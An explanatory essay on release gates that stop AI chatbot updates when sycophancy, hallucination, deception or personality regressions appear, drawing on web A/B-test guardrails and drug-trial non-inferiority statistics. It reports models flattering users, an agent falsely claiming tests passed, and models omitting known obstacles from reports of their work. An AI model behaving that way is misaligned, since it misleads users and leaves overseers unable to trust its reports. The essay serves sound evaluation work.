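# Making behavioral regressions block AI model launches

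## What it means for a behavior to block a launch

Companies that run AI chatbots often replace the model behind the product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released five major updates to its GPT-4o model within a year of launching it. An update is a new version of a deployed model, which engineers usually make by training the same base model further. Most updates improve something, such as how much users like the answers or how well the model scores in mathematics and programming. The same update can also make the model more flattering, less truthful or less honest about its own work. A behavioral regression is a change for the worse, relative to the version now in use, in how a model treats users or reports facts.

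A new version of a model (the candidate) must pass a set of checks, called launch gates, before it is released to the public. If a team finds a behavioral regression at a gate, it can weigh the loss against the gains and release the candidate anyway. Or it can treat the regression as a blocker, which stops the release whatever the candidate gains elsewhere. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behavioral regressions as blockers, days after it began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much. Whether such a promise can work depends a good deal on how companies build and test their models.

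### How a deployed model changes

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely.

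Different reward signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, or whether it fits the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that researchers measured what users like directly, by showing ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices.

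How the signals are weighted matters as much as which signals are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer to the same prompt scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training then pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody asked for that.

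Engineers also rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them into a single updated model. Adjustments that look harmless alone can cause harm when combined, so only testing the combined model can show whether it is fit to release.

### The checks before release

Offline evaluations come early in the process and test the model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. At OpenAI, they cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Engineers can easily repeat them on the old and new versions and compare the scores, but the tests will not reveal a fault that nobody wrote prompts for.

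Expert testing partly fills that gap. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the candidate and form an impression of it, in sessions OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations are more formal. In 2025 OpenAI's mostly covered direct harms by malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide or health. The company also tested its most advanced models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming).

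A candidate that passes these checks goes into a small A/B test, the first check that involves real users. Randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test is poor at detecting flattery because people often enjoy being flattered, which raises the ratings.

The staged rollout comes last, with the developer widening access step by step and watching for problems. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for instance, announced a limited preview in June 2026, with general availability to follow. Gates can also come much earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks on its own, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An alignment evaluation tests, among other things, whether a model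 stays within what people have authorized it to do, and the model has to pass it before OpenAI's own staff can use the model.

### Four behaviors

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Suppose a user says he will quit his job to sell hand-knitted phone covers and asks for an opinion on his plan, which mentions neither costs nor customers. A sycophantic reply calls the plan visionary and urges him to hand in his notice, while a frank reply asks how many covers he has sold. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the GPT-4o update, describes sycophancy as excessive alignment with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful.

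Making that countable takes more work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly, according to criteria the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

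A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a user asks when the bridge in her town opened, and the model gives the wrong year and names the wrong architect without expressing any doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (published safety report) for an August update of ChatGPT, reports both the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for these errors. An update that only makes answers longer can increase the share of responses with an error without changing the share of claims that are wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with ten claims contains an error about 18% of the time, and a response with twenty claims about 33% of the time.

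In release tests, deception means misleading a user about what the model did, knows or found. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program and run its tests might report that all tests passed when the test software had failed to start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, lists tests named "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under a heading for deceptive interactions with users. (A "blocker" here is apparently an obstacle to the task, not to a launch.) Leaving things out can also mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these later models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

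People usually distinguish deception from hallucination by cause. Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025) attributes hallucination to gaps in training data and contrasts it with scheming, where a model hides its true objectives. It is hard for a release test to establish which of these caused a false report. It is much easier to check the narrower question of whether the agent's report matches the log of what it did, and that is probably what matters to a user with a broken program.

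Personality change differs from the other kinds of regression because it need not make the model worse. Suppose a user mentions that her dog died this morning. The old version offers two sentences of sympathy and asks about the dog, while the new one gives a numbered list of cremation options. Some people would prefer the list. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, a single default "can't capture every preference". A personality change is a regression only relative to some standard of how the model should behave, so somebody has to write that standard down.

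### Tracked, weighed or blocking

A company can measure all four behaviors and still let none of them affect a release. In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". Its safety evaluations could block a launch. An outsider reading a table of scores could not have told which evaluations were blocking and which were not.

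Some release software makes the difference explicit. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for business systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Each measure has one of three modes: observe, review or block. A failure in observe mode goes only into the report, one in review mode sends the case to a human consultant, and one in block mode stops the release. A measure's mode can change. For example, scores from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, typically start in review mode and can move to block mode once the team has checked the judge against human labels.

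A hypothetical chatbot update shows why it matters whether a behavior can block a launch. In side-by-side comparisons, 56% of users prefer the new version. On the same 1,000 test conversations, the old version flatters the user in 80 (8%) and the new version in 130 (13%).

If the company merely tracks flattery, it records the 13% and releases the update. If it weighs flattery against gains, it has to decide whether the preference result is worth five more points of flattery. A team under pressure to grow may well decide that it is, and might accept even more flattery for a bigger gain in preference. If flattery is a blocking measure and the rule allows a rise of at most two points, the company can't release the update, even if 90% of users prefer it. The engineers have to find the change that caused the rise, remove it or retrain, and test again, and users go without the update's improvements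 in the meantime.

Weighing the gain against the loss works less well in this case because some of the 56% may prefer the new version because it flatters them. The same flattery would then count once as a loss and again as a gain in user preference. This is probably the best simple reason not to weigh sycophancy against other changes at all. The reason is weaker for an update that, say, writes much better code and hallucinates slightly more.

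Real decisions often don't fit neatly into the three categories. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of messages from the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so violations roughly tripled on prompts that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. OpenAI called the regression statistically significant but released the model, saying that its online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses. It weighed one piece of evidence against another, which a strict blocking rule would not have allowed, but it did not openly trade safety for popularity.

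A company can describe a blocked launch in terms of two different decision rules, a bar and a trade-off. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (The Blaze, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying both that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that in safety "there's always a trade-off".

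### Fixed limits, relative limits and vetoes

The simplest way to block a launch is to set the same fixed limit for every candidate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a version with five quality dimensions, in which a build goes forward only if it meets the threshold on all of them. A build that narrowly misses is put on hold for engineers to examine, and one that scores below a critical line is rejected immediately. That line could be 70% of the target, or 0.63 for a target of 0.90.

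A relative limit caps how much worse the candidate may be than an earlier version. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which trains a small model on tasks the model proposes for itself, allows accuracy to drop by at most 0.05 on each earlier release's test set. A small test can show a drop by chance, so Zeloni and colleagues' gate estimates the probability that the candidate's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the earlier version's. By default, the gate blocks the candidate if that probability is at least 80% and calls for human review if it is between 50% and 80%.

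Such comparisons can reveal regressions that headline scores don't show. *Alteron* (2026) is a tool that compares successive versions of text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. In a small pilot of 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 behavioral regressions, 11 of them serious enough under its rules to stop a release. Classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, so the result is only suggestive.

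The two kinds of limit can give different results for the same model. The hypothetical update above, at 13% flattery, passes a fixed limit of 15% but fails a relative limit of two points. If the old version had flattered in 20% of conversations and the new one in 17%, the fixed limit would have blocked an improvement and left the worse model in service. Under a relative limit, small increases can add up. Five updates that each add two points of flattery all pass, and together they raise the rate from 8% to 18%.

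Whether a behavior blocks a launch also depends on which earlier version serves as the baseline. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free tier, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model. A rule against any worsening on these measures would have blocked the update if the baseline were the October 7 version, but not if it were the August model.

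In an expert veto, people who know the model well talk to the candidate and can stop it if something seems wrong, without needing a number to justify the decision. Only this kind of block can catch a fault that no test covers yet. It is also the hardest to use, because the experts may have little more than a feeling to set against a page of good results. The newsletter Interconnects wrote, "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" OpenAI launched the April 2025 GPT-4o update even though experts had such a feeling about it.

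### Where the line comes from

Some checks have a natural threshold for failure. A system that leaks customers' personal data even once has failed. Zeloni and colleagues reserve block mode for critical violations of roughly this sort.

Sycophancy, hallucination and personality are not like that, and deception is only partly like that. A chatbot that never agreed with anyone, or never encouraged anyone, would be useless, so the right amount of warmth is not zero, and sensible people disagree about where warmth becomes flattery. The measured rate also depends heavily on which conversations are tested. Anthropic's figure would have been 38% instead of 9% if the test had included only conversations about spirituality.

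A company also cannot easily set a launch threshold by working backward from the harm it would allow. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so one percent of them is more than nine million people. But OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A two-point increase in the error rate on such a test could therefore mean that a great many more people are misled each week, or very few.

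Designers of release gates mostly leave it to others to decide how much regression should block a launch. *AgentDevel* (2026), a release procedure for AI agents that revise themselves, counts the tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails, but it sets no universal limit on them. Zeloni and colleagues treat the tolerated drop as a risk parameter to set for each client. That seems fair for a toolmaker, but someone at the company then has to choose the limit, preferably before the results come in, since a team that chooses afterward can nearly always find a limit that its candidate passes.

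## Guardrail metrics in online experiments, 2007 to 2024

Long before chatbots, web companies had to decide in advance how to judge a change to their product. Search engines and online shops constantly change their pages and ranking software, and the people who propose the changes are bad at guessing which ones will help. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on web experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve. Companies therefore used A/B tests to decide which changes to adopt. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, ran more than 10,000 experiments a year.

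### One score for many experiments

*Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) explains how to run an A/B test on a website. Each user should see the same version on every visit, and the experiment should run for at least a week or two, because weekend visitors often differ from weekday ones. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, analysts can attribute a later difference to the change being tested if it is too large to be chance.

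The test still needs a definition of "better". An overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure a company uses to judge whether an experiment succeeded. A shop could use the share of visitors who buy something, its revenue, the amount it expects a customer to spend over the years, or a weighted combination of these. Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield recommended a single number because the company then makes its tradeoffs once and applies them to every experiment. Suppose a shop decides that a repeat visit is worth two dollars of sales. If a team's new page earns an extra dollar per customer but loses one repeat visit per customer, the team can't then argue that visits matter less this time.

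They also urged companies to agree on the OEC before running the experiment, partly for a statistical reason. At the usual 95% confidence level, a change that does nothing will still look significant on about one measure in twenty, so a team that checks twenty measures can expect to find about one "effect" by luck.

A good overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is hard to choose because it must be measurable within a week or two and still predict progress toward the company's long-term goals. Profit is a poor choice because a shop can increase it immediately by raising prices and then lose customers later.

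### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that showed some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives were judging progress by the company's share of all web searches and by revenue, so these reasonable-looking measures made the broken version look like a large success.

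People who got bad results searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked more on the ads, which looked more relevant beside the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

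Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC) for A/B tests. A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Sessions per user are easier to interpret than queries per session, because satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session may rise because people can't find what they want or fall because they have given up. The number of users can't be used to compare the versions, because the experimenters fix it when they decide how many people get each one.

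The choice of metric can determine whether a team launches a change. Suppose the average user visits 10 times a month and makes 2 queries per visit, for a total of 20. A new version with worse results raises queries per visit to 2.4 but reduces visits to 9, for a total of 21.6 queries. Queries rise 8% and visits fall 10%, so the team would launch the worse version if it judged by queries but reject it if it judged by visits.

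Bing could not have used revenue to distinguish the bug from a real improvement either. In 2012 a Bing engineer tried a new layout for ad headlines, and within hours it triggered an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. The 12% gain was real and worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the change the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history, yet the bug increased revenue by much more. The headline change deserved to launch because it raised revenue without significantly hurting measures of user experience.

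The programmer Linden (2012) recalled that pop-up ads won Amazon's A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. His colleagues eventually showed that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it, and Amazon took them down.

### From a score to a guardrail

A company can include measures of user experience in the OEC, as Bing did, but because the OEC is a weighted sum, a large enough gain in revenue can still outweigh a worse experience. A company may also want to rule out some harms regardless of the gain. Kohavi, Tang and Xu imagine a cruise line that runs experiments on its food and lighting. No improvement in dinner would justify making the ship less safe, so the line can treat passenger safety as a guardrail metric, which a change need not improve but must not harm. They give crashes as the software equivalent.

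Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a very high weight in the OEC would do the same job as a guardrail. That is roughly right if the weight is so high that no realistic gain could outweigh the harm. But even when changes have no effect on crashes, the measured crash rate will be slightly higher about half the time by chance. A company that allowed no increase would reject about half of its harmless changes, so a guardrail also needs a stated tolerance. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, for example, treats guardrails as non-inferiority tests, which a change passes only if the data show that any loss is smaller than a set margin.

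Product teams also use the term "counter-metric" for a guardrail that they pair with a particular target to catch the easiest harmful way of reaching it. For example, a team that has to raise ad revenue might watch how many people leave the site, because the easiest way to raise ad revenue is to cover the page with ads.

A change can also pass a guardrail merely because the experiment was too small. Kohavi and colleagues warned in 2007 against launching a change on the grounds that it "does not hurt anything" when the test had simply found no significant difference. They gave a rule of thumb for the number of users an experiment needs:

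n = (4rσ / Δ)²

Here r is the number of versions, σ is the standard deviation of the measure (how much it varies from user to user), and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the paper's example, 5% of a shop's visitors buy something and spend about $75 each, so the average visitor spends $3.75, with a standard deviation of $30. A 5% change in revenue is about 19 cents per visitor, and with two versions the shop needs more than 1.6 million users to detect it reliably. A team that ran the same test on 100,000 users would probably miss a 5% loss and might well report that the change did no harm.

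### Checks on the experiment itself

Some guardrails check whether the experiment can be trusted, rather than protecting users or revenue. The best known is a check for sample ratio mismatch, a difference in size between the two groups that is larger than chance can explain. Vermeer's guide to these checks, *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives the example of a planned even split that ends with 600 users in one group and 400 in the other. If the assignment software worked properly, a split that uneven would occur about once in four billion experiments. In larger experiments, a much smaller imbalance is suspicious. With a million users, a split of 50.2% to 49.8% would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand experiments.

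A mismatch matters because the missing users are rarely random. Suppose a new page crashes on old phones before the software can record the visit. People with old phones are then missing from the new version's results but not the old version's, so the new page looks better because its results leave out the people it served worst. Microsoft reported that about 6% of its A/B tests had a mismatch, and that LinkedIn had once found one in about 10% of the tests that count only users who meet some condition, such as reaching a certain page.

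If one of these checks fails, for example because the groups don't match, the company has learned almost nothing about the change and has to find the fault and run the test again. An excessive rise in cancellations, by contrast, is evidence against the change itself. An unexpectedly good result can also be a sign of a faulty test, which is why Bing had an alert for revenue that was too high.

### Airbnb's escalation rules

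Large companies also have reason to use guardrails because a change that helps one team can hurt another. For example, a travel site's fraud team may add a check that annoys honest customers, and the bookings team may not find out until after the launch. Such side effects are common. It was not unusual for an experiment to raise or lower revenue by 1% unintentionally (Bing, 2013).

Airbnb built a system to catch these effects before launch. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which summarizes an account by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three rules. The impact rule flags a change if a protected measure falls by more than a set percentage, t. The power rule requires the standard error (the usual size of the chance error in the estimate) to be smaller than a set fraction of t, such as 0.8, so teams must run the experiment long enough to meet it. The third rule, meant for especially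 sensitive measures such as revenue, flags any statistically significant fall, however small.

The table shows how the rules apply to four invented results when t is 1% and the fraction is 0.8, so the standard error must be below 0.8%.

| Estimated change | Standard error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3% | 0.4% | Passes all three rules |
| +0.2% | 0.9% | Fails the power rule: the test has too few users |
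| −1.2% | 0.7% | Fails the impact rule, although the fall could be chance |
| −0.6% | 0.2% | Passes the first two rules but fails the third, if that rule covers the measure |

Stricter settings make experiments slower. Halving the permitted fraction from 0.8 to 0.4 requires four times as many users, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users. Airbnb also allows a larger t for experiments that include a smaller share of its users, so that these finish in a similar time. That seems reasonable if the change will only ever reach those users, because a 2% loss among a quarter of users is only a 0.5% loss across the whole site. The looser limit would be harder to defend if Airbnb later gave the change to everyone.

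A change that fails a rule goes to the affected teams and other interested staff for further analysis, but the failure does not itself stop the launch. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb eventually stopped roughly five of them. The other 20 presumably launched, some perhaps after changes. In the terms Zeloni and colleagues use for their release gate, Airbnb's guardrails are in review mode, not block mode.

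There is a good statistical case for having somebody review a failed change instead of blocking it automatically, because an automatic block would stop many good changes. If an experiment only just satisfies the power rule, with a standard error of 0.8 times the limit t, a change with no effect will fail the impact rule about 11% of the time. If Airbnb protected ten unrelated measures this way, about two-thirds of harmless changes would fail on at least one. The rule also misses some real harm, since a change that truly lowers a measure by twice the limit will pass about 11% of the time.

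The low share of stopped experiments could also mean that many of the twenty did real damage to some team's measure, and the reviewers decided that the gain elsewhere was worth it. The totals don't show which were false alarms and which were tradeoffs. Either way, the guardrail mainly changes who takes part in the decision, because a team can no longer launch a change that hurts another team without that team hearing about it.

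Web companies have rules that stop a test automatically, but they apply mostly to its early stages. Kohavi and colleagues recommended in 2007 that a company start by giving the new version to perhaps 0.1% of users and raise the share in steps to 50%, with software that cuts it to zero if the new version does significantly worse. Large faults show up quickly even in small groups, so few people see them. This blocks a new version only when its faults are obvious in the data within hours, and a person can still decide to fix the change and try again.

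### When visits were the guardrail

A 2020 case at Facebook shows that a guardrail can also protect the wrong thing. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes a series of experiments that employees called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with many viewers were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would rate bad and to move them down in the news feed.

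In early tests the algorithm reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook called this measure sessions, and executives watched it closely. According to an internal summary, the results were good apart from the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment the team applied the algorithm to a larger set of posts but moved each one down less. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

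Visits worked as the guardrail here, since no version that reduced them went ahead. The team could compromise on the amount of harmful content. Nobody needed to write this down as a policy, because employees knew that executives watched visits closely.

The case also complicates the lesson of the Bing bug. Bing relied on sessions per user because people who are satisfied with a search engine return to it. On a social network, people may also return because a post made them angry, so a fall in visits could mean that the product has improved. It could equally mean that the algorithm was hiding posts people enjoyed, and the Times did not report how large the fall was. There is good evidence that the company chose between the two versions based on visits, but weaker evidence that this was the wrong choice for users.

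Facebook disputed the broader account. A spokesman told the Times that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. In written answers to US senators, Meta (2023), formerly Facebook, said that no single metric determined how it evaluated its teams, and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content. It also said that many changes went through an "Integrity Review" before launch.

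These answers don't cover the 2020 case, where both engagement and problematic content went down. Senator Coons asked how the company resolved tensions between its main goals and its integrity measures, and who decided. Meta replied that safety and security were an important part of how it assessed its apps. In that reply, Meta did not say whether an increase in harmful content could ever stop a launch, or whether somebody would weigh it against everything else.

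### What carries over to model updates

Much of this practice suits chatbots. A company can agree on its metrics before it sees the results, and widen access in stages with an automatic stop. It can also check whether its test groups are still comparable. Suppose a new model is slow to answer, and some users leave before the first reply arrives. If the company counts only people who received a reply, the new model's results leave out the impatient users and its average rating goes up.

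A guardrail covers only what the company records. A website's software logs a crash when a page fails, but when a chatbot tells a user the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, the log contains a fluent answer and perhaps a thumbs-up. The ratings and usage data from OpenAI's A/B tests don't directly measure whether an answer was true. To put a guardrail on false statements, a company needs a person or a model judge to grade the conversations.

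Grading conversations takes far more work than counting clicks. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 8% of conversations, and the limit on any increase is two percentage points. By the 2007 rule of thumb, a company needs nearly 12,000 graded conversations to detect a rise to 10% reliably. That is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but flattery, unlike a crash, has to be defined well enough for graders to make 12,000 consistent judgments.

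Experiments also typically last only a few weeks, so they can miss harm that appears later. The man who quits his job to sell knitted phone covers may be delighted with his chatbot throughout the test. Bing could expect people who got bad search results to return less often, so counting sessions gave some protection against a bad change. But users may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, in which case adding return visits to the OEC would make the problem worse.

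A guardrail on user satisfaction could even block an update that removes flattery. If people like flattery, the update will probably lower their ratings, just as Facebook's first algorithm lowered visits. A company with a strict limit on falls in satisfaction would then have to keep the flattering model or, as Facebook did, ship a weaker fix.

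## Non-inferiority tests and tolerance margins

A company that puts a guardrail on flattery itself still has to decide how much evidence it needs. If it blocks an update only when a test finds significantly more flattery than before, it could release a harmful update. Kohavi and colleagues warned against this kind of rule in 2007 because a small test can easily miss real harm.

Suppose a company gives 500 prompts to the old version of its chatbot and 500 different prompts of the same kind to the new version. The old version flatters the user in 50 answers (10%) and the new one in 65 (13%). If the two versions flattered equally often, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so the update passes.

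If the true rate rises from 10% to 13%, a test of this size misses the increase about two-thirds of the time. With 100 prompts per version, the test misses it about 90% of the time, so a team that wants to launch has an incentive to test as little as possible.

A 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. Here it runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so the company can't tell whether the update is harmless or very bad. The registered plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to run more cheaply, rules out this mistake: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

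### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the update does too much harm, and the company has to produce data that rule this out. It first fixes a margin, m, the largest worsening it will tolerate. If p_old and p_new are the true rates of flattery, the two hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: p_new − p_old ≥ m

alternative: p_new − p_old < m

The update passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the worsening lies below m:

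upper limit = observed rise + 1.96 × √[p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n]

Here n is the number of prompts per version, and the square root is the standard error, about 2 points in the example. The upper limit is therefore about 3 + 1.96 × 2, or 7 points. The update fails because this exceeds the two-point margin. An update that truly adds two points has a 2.5% chance of passing (the one-sided alpha), whatever the size of the test.

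A small test now makes it harder for the team to launch. If both versions truly flatter in 10% of answers, the update passes a test with 500 prompts per version only about 18% of the time.

The release gate by Zeloni and colleagues is much more lenient than a non-inferiority test. By default, it blocks a candidate only when an excessive drop is at least 80% likely, while a non-inferiority test roughly amounts to blocking the candidate unless that probability is below 2.5%.

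An update can pass a non-inferiority test even if it is worse than the previous version. Suppose a company tests each version on 100,000 prompts and finds that flattery has risen from 10% to 10.5%, with a confidence interval for the rise of 0.2 to 0.8 points. The rise is almost certainly real, but the update passes if the margin is two points. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, produced a similar result. Four of twelve models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the study had set a margin of ten.

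### How many prompts a gate needs

A company can work out beforehand how many prompts it needs to pass a harmless update reliably:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (m − d)²

Here d is the worsening the company expects, usually zero. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided alpha of 0.025, z_α is 1.960. The power of the test is the chance that an acceptable update passes, and for 90% power z_β is 1.282. If both versions flatter in 10% of answers and the margin is two points, the company needs

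n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × 0.18 / 0.02² ≈ 4,730 prompts per version.

Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of prompts to about 18,900. The number also depends heavily on the update's true effect. With a two-point margin and the same reliability, the company needs about 19,700 prompts per version if the update adds one point of flattery, but only about 2,000 if it removes one point. A team that expects a borderline result therefore needs a much larger test.

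Testing both versions on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the example with 500 prompts, suppose both versions flatter on the same 40 prompts, only the old one on another 10, and only the new one on another 25. The totals are still 50 and 65. The 40 shared prompts don't help show which version flatters more, so a paired test (McNemar's) compares only the 25 with the 10. The p-value falls from 0.14 to about 0.02 because the paired test removes the variation in how much different prompts invite flattery.

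For a non-inferiority test on the same prompts, if the update makes no real difference, the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × s / m²

where s is the share of prompts on which the two versions behave differently. If that share is 6%, the company needs about 1,580 prompts instead of 4,730 for each version. If the two versions flattered on completely unrelated prompts, s would be 18% and the number of answers to grade would not fall at all. Most updates start from the same base model as the version they replace, so the real share is probably much lower than that.

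These formulas assume that prompts are independent, which is often untrue. Test writers may write one scenario, such as a user with a bad business plan, and then produce ten variations of it. A model that flatters the user on one variation will probably do so on the rest. With k variations of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between their results, a test of n prompts is only as informative as n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent prompts. If k is 10 and ρ is 0.3, a test of 4,730 prompts is as informative as fewer than 1,300 independent ones. Analysts who ignore this report error bars that are too narrow and pass updates they should have blocked. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for comparing two prediction models on clustered data.

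A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models turn written instructions into workflows, acknowledges running each setup only once, so its error bars leave out the variation between runs. A company can run each prompt several times and average the results, but repeated runs don't replace testing on more prompts.

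### Where the margin comes from

Non-inferiority tests come from medicine. When a drug already prevents deaths, researchers can't ethically give half their patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be slightly less effective and still be worth having, for example because it has fewer side effects. The researchers have to show that any loss of effectiveness is small enough that the new drug is still better than a placebo.

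In July 2000 the International Conference on Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed a guideline called E10 for adoption in the European Union, Japan and the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as guidance. Under E10, researchers choose the margin before the trial, and it can't exceed the smallest benefit that the existing drug reliably has over a placebo. If the existing drug cures ten more patients in a hundred than a placebo does, a new drug that could be ten points worse might be no better than the placebo. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) refers to E9, a companion guideline on statistics, for how to set the margin when designing a trial.

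The 2016 guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit that researchers can assume the existing drug has, and M2 is the largest part of it that doctors would accept losing. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. M1 was the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points. The regulators decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

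M1 comes mostly from data, but M2 is a judgment that depends partly on what is practical. According to the guidance, researchers running large heart trials seldom insist on keeping more than half of the benefit, even when there are good medical reasons to, because the trial would become too large to run. They can also choose a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects. So drug regulators weigh gains against losses when they set the margin, before anyone knows the result.

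The FDA is also stricter about M1 than about M2. A drug will usually fail if the trial can't rule out a loss of the whole benefit. But the FDA may still accept a drug if the trial rules out losses above 52% when the plan called for 50%. An AI company could similarly block every update that might exceed an outer limit and send updates that narrowly miss a tighter limit to human reviewers.

Flattery is more like a side effect than a loss of benefit, and the FDA's guidance leaves out safety. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers safety in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). For a safety comparison, the margin is an acceptable increase in risk, which researchers have to justify on medical grounds. The draft strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial. A chatbot company has no placebo trials from which to estimate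 M1, so its limit on flattery rests only on a judgment about how much more flattery is tolerable.

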